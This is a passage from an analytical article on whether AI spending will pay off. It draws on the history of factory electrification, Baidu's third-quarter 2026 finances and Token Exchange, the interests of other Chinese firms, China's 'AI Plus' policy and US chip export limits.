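The main reason for the delay was that factories already had working steam or water power. Replacing a building and its machinery before they wore out usually wasn't profitable. Many owners chose a compromise called group drive, in which one electric motor turned a shaft for several machines. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, came later. Devine (1983) found in *From Shafts to Wires* that energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

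Unit drive made it easier to rearrange the machines. It also let owners build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, and workers could change one department without stopping the whole plant. This supports Li's point that the gains depended on reorganising the work.

But the reorganisation also depended on things that a factory owner couldn't control. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, as large regional power stations replaced generators at individual factories. Labour became more expensive at about the same time, as mass immigration from Europe ended. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier, which gave employers a stronger reason to get more out of each worker. Even if Li's advice is sound, companies that follow it may not earn more until AI is cheaper or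 labour is scarcer.

David and Wright also note that Henry Ford deliberately shared the engineering details of his assembly line, which helped it spread through other industries in the 1920s. Li, by contrast, told companies that what they taught their AI systems would be hard for rivals to copy. That is attractive for the first company to succeed, but the gains will spread more slowly if every company has to work out for itself how to use AI.

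Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) quotes the economist Richard Langlois, who credited the boom more to American institutions that let new businesses replace old ones than to electricity. He noted that productivity grew in many sectors in the 1920s. But electricity was useful almost everywhere too, so broad growth doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations. David and Wright's better evidence is that the industries that electrified more also got more out of their capital. That favours electricity as an important cause, though probably not the only one.

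### Where the comparison fails

Companies are adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. About three years after ChatGPT appeared, 69% of the companies in the four-country survey used some kind of AI. An insurer can also change how it handles claims without rebuilding its office, although old software and habits will slow it down. These are good reasons to expect a delay shorter than four decades.

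But a power station could earn money for decades, so its owner could survive a slow start, while AI chips lose their value within years.

In an invented example, a company spends 100 on chips that last five years and then have no value. If borrowing were free, the company would need to earn 20 a year after electricity and other running costs. If it has to earn 10% a year for its lenders and investors, it needs 26.4 a year.

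If customers gain nothing from AI for the first three years and refuse to pay until they do, the company has only two years left to recover its money. The table compares this hypothetical case with a hypothetical power station that also costs 100 but lasts 30 years.

| What the company buys for 100 | Yearly income needed if customers pay from the first year | Yearly income needed if they pay from the fourth year |
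| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that last 5 years | 26.4 | 76.7 |
| Power station that lasts 30 years | 10.6 | 14.4 |

A three-year delay raises the income the power station needs by about a third, but nearly triples the income the chips need. If the chip owner could still charge only 26.4 a year, it would recover about 34 of the 100 it invested, after allowing for the 10% return.

Even that may be too hopeful, because old chips usually rent for less than new ones. If the rent fell by 20% a year, it would be about half its original level in the fourth year. Li said rents for AI infrastructure were rising in autumn 2026, which helps owners as long as it lasts. But customers who arrive three years late may prefer to rent newer chips.

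### How long will customers wait?

Many customers are already paying before they see a gain. If they keep paying for all five years, the chip owner in the example breaks even, and the customers bear the cost of the delay. If they cancel after two years and never return, the owner recovers about 46 of its 100. If they return for the last two years, it recovers about 80, so a single year without customers loses the owner about a fifth of its investment.

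In autumn 2026, there was evidence that some companies were losing patience with AI spending. *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reported an economist's warning that mainstream American companies were pulling back on AI spending and that only technology companies had benefited so far. *AI isn't having much of an effect on company profits* (Hale, 2026) described AI budgets as under pressure. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of running costs.

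Most companies still seemed willing to wait for returns, however. An executive at the consultancy EY said that clients were not seeing substantial revenue gains or cost savings, but that none had asked to slow their spending, according to The Information's *Businesses Still Don’t See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says*. EY's clients may be keener on AI than the average company, but in McKinsey's broader sample, 60% still expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

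Companies may also find it hard to decide what to cancel. In November, Deloitte reported that some businesses were finally seeing a return on AI but still lacked insight into what worked, according to *'The progress is real'* (Hale, 2026). A company in that position could cut a profitable use along with a wasteful one, or keep paying for both. McKinsey's most successful AI users were twice as likely as others to have a defined way to measure what their AI projects achieve, and about three times as likely to have fundamentally redesigned how they work, as Li recommends. But there were only 92 of them, and companies already making money from AI can more easily afford to reorganise.

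## What did the speakers' companies and Chinese policy have at stake?

Baidu rents computing power to the kind of companies Robin Li was worried about. That business was growing fast in autumn 2026, while Baidu's own AI applications had stopped growing. Xiaomi would gain if more of AI's value moved into devices, and Unitree would gain if more moved into robots. These interests are a good reason to check the executives' claims, but they don't make the claims wrong, and Baidu's accounts support much of Li's argument. None of the three companies seems to have planned to spend less on AI.

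### Baidu's third quarter

Baidu published its results for the quarter to 30 September on 16 November, the day before Li spoke. Revenue was 30.8 billion yuan, down 1% from a year earlier. Excluding the video service iQiyi, revenue was 25 billion yuan, up 1%. The table's figures come from 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), a summary of Baidu's filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, except for the advertising total, which is from EconoTimes.

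| Part of Baidu | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI cloud infrastructure | 8.2 billion yuan | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 billion yuan | About 0% |
| AI-native marketing | 2.4 billion yuan | −15% |
| All online advertising, including AI-native marketing | 11.9 billion yuan | −22% |

Li told the summit that AI's value lies in applications, but Baidu's growth came entirely from renting out computing power and selling access to models. AI-native marketing, which includes agents and digital presenters for advertisers, had grown by 262% a year earlier. Baidu then called it a second source of growth, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

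Baidu blamed the fall in this business on the economy, competition and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of income. An AI model now often puts a finished answer at the top of Baidu's results page, so fewer people click on the advertisements below, as 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) explains. Baidu therefore illustrates Li's own complaint, because it has put AI into its main product and so far the product earns less. AI search isn't the only cause, because the Baidu app also lost about 104 million of its 708 million monthly users in a year.

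Baidu's cloud revenue grew by 4 billion yuan, more than the 3.4 billion it lost in advertising revenue, but this didn't replace the lost profit. 快马财媒 puts the gross margin on search advertising at more than 70%, so the lost advertising would have produced about 2.4 billion yuan in gross profit. To match that, the added cloud revenue would need a gross margin of about 60%, and renting out computing power is usually much less profitable. Baidu's overall gross margin fell from 41.2% to 35.4%.

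Baidu's net profit was 1.395 billion yuan, below the 1.65 billion analysts had expected, according to Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026). Its Hong Kong shares fell 5.8% on the day of Li's speech and closed at their lowest level in five years, 凤凰网财经's *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (2026) reported. The speech probably had little to do with the fall, since Baidu's US shares had already dropped 5.4% the night before, after the results came out, and technology shares were falling generally.

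### From light assets to heavy ones

Li also said in Shenzhen that AI was making Baidu asset-heavy and more dependent on capital because it now has to buy a lot of computing power, Yicai reported. People used to think of internet companies as asset-light, meaning that they need little equipment for the money they make.

The change shows in Baidu's cash flow. Its capital spending in the third quarter was 7.3 billion yuan and its free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital spending, was minus 4.7 billion, according to 凤凰网财经. Its operations therefore produced about 2.6 billion yuan, little more than a third of what it invested.

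Baidu can afford this for years. It had 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments, enough to cover nearly 15 years at the third quarter's rate, although it also has debts. Investors valued the whole company at about HK$190 billion, or very roughly 165 billion yuan, much less than its cash and investments. The debts explain some of the gap, but investors may also fear that Baidu will spend the money on unprofitable projects.

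On its earnings call, Baidu said its returns on this spending were improving, with a higher profit and profit margin in AI cloud infrastructure and investments paying for themselves sooner, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会* (2026). That account doesn't give the margin or the payback period, so we can't tell how good the returns are.

Customers are also signing longer contracts. Baidu's three largest GPU cloud customers all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, one for six times as long as before, according to *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a promotional article on Caixin's website. If a customer signs for three years at 100 million yuan a year and finds after the first year that AI adds nothing to its profit, it still owes Baidu 200 million yuan. Such contracts move much of the risk of a bubble from Baidu to its customers, as long as the customers can pay.

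They don't protect Baidu from its equipment going out of date. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu wrote off 16.2 billion yuan of long-lived assets, more than it would invest in six months at its current rate. It said some of its infrastructure no longer met modern standards of computing efficiency.

Li's warning therefore only partly served Baidu's interests. It helped him promote agents and reorganisation, but a cloud seller who cared only about next quarter's sales would be unlikely to tell customers that most of them earn nothing extra from AI. The same promotional article reports that companies which used to pile up tokens have started to tighten their budgets, a change Baidu had good reason to worry about.

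Driverless taxis, Li's favourite application, are too small a business to rescue Baidu's results soon. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that they drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. Even if passengers had paid 2.5 yuan for each of those kilometres, the taxis would have earned 85 million yuan, about 0.3% of Baidu's revenue outside iQiyi.

### The Token Exchange

The token marketplace that Baidu launched at Baidu World, the Token Exchange (词元所), had already been running for a month. Li compared it to a stock exchange, which helps investors find good companies.

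The exchange is meant to solve a trust problem. Many customers buy tokens from resellers and cannot easily check which model they are getting. A reseller could charge 10 yuan per million tokens for a leading model, quietly use one that costs 2 yuan, and keep the difference. The customer would notice only that the answers were worse than expected.

Before a supplier can join, Baidu compares the model's "fingerprint" with that of the genuine model, then tests its abilities, performance and availability, and it keeps monitoring the service afterwards. 杨 (2026), in *百度世界大会2026*, adds that Baidu also rates suppliers on criteria such as service quality and legal compliance, publishes their records, and warns customers when a supplier's rating falls.

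This could help with the problem Li described. If a company has been paying for a good model and getting a poor one, an honest supplier might be enough to make its AI profitable. Easier comparison should also push prices down. But Baidu competes with the companies it lists, a conflict of interest that a stock exchange normally avoids. The exchange offers more than 40 models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu's own Ernie, and Baidu decides how they are tested and rated. In 中国商报's *百度推出大模型交易所* (2026), telecoms analyst Ma Jihua questioned whether the platform could be fair and expected it to give Baidu more control over how customers reach models.

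That control is probably worth more to Baidu than the commission. The exchange was handling more than 700 billion tokens a day. Customers would spend about 1.3 billion yuan a year at a hypothetical average price of 5 yuan per million tokens. A 10% commission would bring in 130 million yuan, which is very little for a company with quarterly revenue of 25 billion yuan excluding iQiyi. But Baidu would also learn what customers buy, and it could sell them cloud services and agents.

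In Shenzhen, Li said the exchange would help ease shortages of computing power, AsiaOne reported. It can direct customers to idle chips, though it can't create new ones. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, says China has a temporary surplus of general computing power and a shortage of advanced computing power, and that some small computing centres have capacity but can't find customers. His comments appear in 财经网's *百度词元所发布首日* (2026), which is publicity for Baidu. If he is right, part of China's computing industry has already overbuilt, even though rents for the best chips are rising.

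### Xiaomi, Unitree and TCL

Lei Jun's view that AI will pay off in physical products is convenient for Xiaomi, which makes its money from them. If the best AI ends up in phones, cars and robots, Xiaomi can charge for it through the price of its products. If people mainly use AI through an app that works on any phone, the app's developer gets most of the benefit, and Xiaomi's phones become harder to tell apart from cheaper ones.

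Xiaomi also has a reason to dislike the rush to build data centres. Data centres use huge numbers of memory chips, which phones need too. In November 2025 Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, warned that more expensive memory would push up phone prices in 2026. The AI boom was therefore raising Xiaomi's costs, and it had not yet produced the AI phone Lei was hoping for.

Xiaomi was still increasing its own spending. Its five-year research and development plan averages more than 40 billion yuan a year, compared with about 24 billion in 2024. The plan covers AI, chips, cars and much else, so it shows confidence in technology generally rather than in AI alone.

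Unitree depends more heavily on one outcome, the breakthrough in generalisation that Wang Xingxing said might be close. The company said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, a large number for such a young industry but far below the millions Wang talked about. Researchers and developers have been important customers, and they buy robots to experiment with, so the robots don't have to do enough useful work to justify their price. Unitree can grow for a while by selling to them, but it needs the breakthrough to reach millions of robots.

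Wang's interest in raising the share price doesn't explain why he spoke openly about the weakness of today's robot models. But his call for more international cooperation does suit Unitree.

Li Dongsheng's objection to a winner-takes-all market also fits the interests of his company, TCL, which would probably pay more for AI if one or two suppliers controlled the best models.

### What other Chinese companies were spending

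Baidu's rivals spend much more. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of about 127 billion a year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan for 2026, roughly half of it on AI chips. If Baidu kept up its third-quarter rate for a year, it would spend about 29 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance made their plans before 2026, so their actual spending may be quite different, but the gap is wide enough that Baidu would still be spending much less.

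In November 2025, Tencent told investors that its capital spending that year would be lower than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. The lower spending doesn't necessarily mean that Tencent had lost confidence in AI.

Baidu could hardly outspend these companies. Its management told analysts that it would not "blindly chase" base models and would develop only the abilities its main businesses need, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. This strategy is sensible for a company in Baidu's position, and it also gives Li a reason to argue, as he has since 2023, that too many companies are developing models and that the value lies elsewhere.

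Baidu released its first chatbot in March 2023, ahead of most Chinese rivals, but has since lost ground with users. 快马财媒 reported that Doubao led China's AI apps in September 2026 with 419 million monthly users, followed by Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao. Baidu's office agent ranked tenth on the same list. The ranking measures popularity, which depends on marketing as well as model quality.

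Researchers don't seem to have ranked Baidu among the leaders either, at least in open-source models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates an account of a Beijing conference that jokingly calls four developers the "Four Heavenly Kings" of open source: Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek. That was in January, and Baidu has released new models since. It says its office agent came first in DeepResearch Bench II, a test of research ability, but one result that the company chose itself is weak evidence of how its models compare overall.

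Baidu's research and development expenses were 7% lower than a year earlier, and its selling and administrative expenses were 17% lower, but these aren't cuts to its AI infrastructure. According to DoNews, management said that recent cloud growth had come mostly from using existing computing power better, and that new investment would speed up in 2027, limited by customer demand and how quickly Baidu could recover the money. Management expected AI cloud revenue to keep growing by more than 80% a year for the next few quarters.

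The day before Li warned of a bubble, Baidu told investors that it would invest more. The two statements are consistent if Baidu builds only for customers who have already signed long contracts. But rivals can reason the same way, and a signed contract shows that a customer expects to need computing power, not that it has made money with it.

### The government's "AI Plus" policy

The Chinese government was also pushing companies to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan's targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

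Li's call for more applications was therefore close to official policy, and safe to say at a summit hosted by a state-backed body. His warning went slightly further than the policy, because the government's targets count how many people and organisations use AI. China could reach its 70% target on time with most companies earning nothing extra from AI, which is the situation Li thought could turn into a bubble.

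Subsidies can make the problem harder to see. Shenzhen, for example, announced in late 2024 that it would offer up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers towards the cost of training models, and up to 100 million for companies that use the models. Suppose a company pays 1 million yuan for an AI service that saves it 800,000, and the city covers 300,000 of the cost. The company is 100,000 yuan better off, so it keeps the service even though the full cost is more than the savings. If the vouchers stop, it has a good reason to cancel.

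There is also a reasonable case for such subsidies, because companies learn from each other's experiments. The first company in an industry to try AI pays for lessons that its competitors then get for less, and a temporary voucher can compensate it for that. The voucher works best if the city later finds out which uses made money, but an adoption target gives officials little reason to check.

### US limits on chips

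The other outside pressure came from the United States. Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips had been renting access to them in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November, two days after the speeches, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This is very likely the measure Caixin reported on the morning of the panels.

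A developer that is short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its current customers. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the Beijing conference in January that delivering services took up most of his team's computing power. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and that a huge amount of it went into research on the next generation of models. A Chinese company therefore has a strong reason to earn what it can from its existing models, whatever its managers think about a bubble.

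But business software is hard to sell in China. Yao Shunyu, an AI researcher at Tencent, told the same conference that American companies were more willing to pay for AI tools, and that many Chinese teams looked for customers abroad as a result. If so, the chip limits are pushing developers towards applications in a market where applications earn relatively little. This could partly explain why Li's customers weren't seeing returns and why Lei found so few companies making money.

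The limits make it harder for Baidu to buy the best foreign chips, but they also give Chinese customers who can't get Nvidia's chips more reason to use Kunlun, which Baidu designs itself. GPU cloud, Kunlun chips and access to models together brought in more than half of Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter.

For China as a whole, the limits probably make overbuilding less likely in the short run, because companies can't fill data centres with chips they can't buy. The limits also keep rents high, which makes renting out computing power look like a healthier business than it might in a freer market. Suppose a data centre buys scarce chips and needs 26 million yuan a year in rent to pay for them. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, or Washington relaxes its rules, the rent could fall to 15 million while the chips still have years left to run. The owner would then lose money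 even if its customers used AI as much as before.
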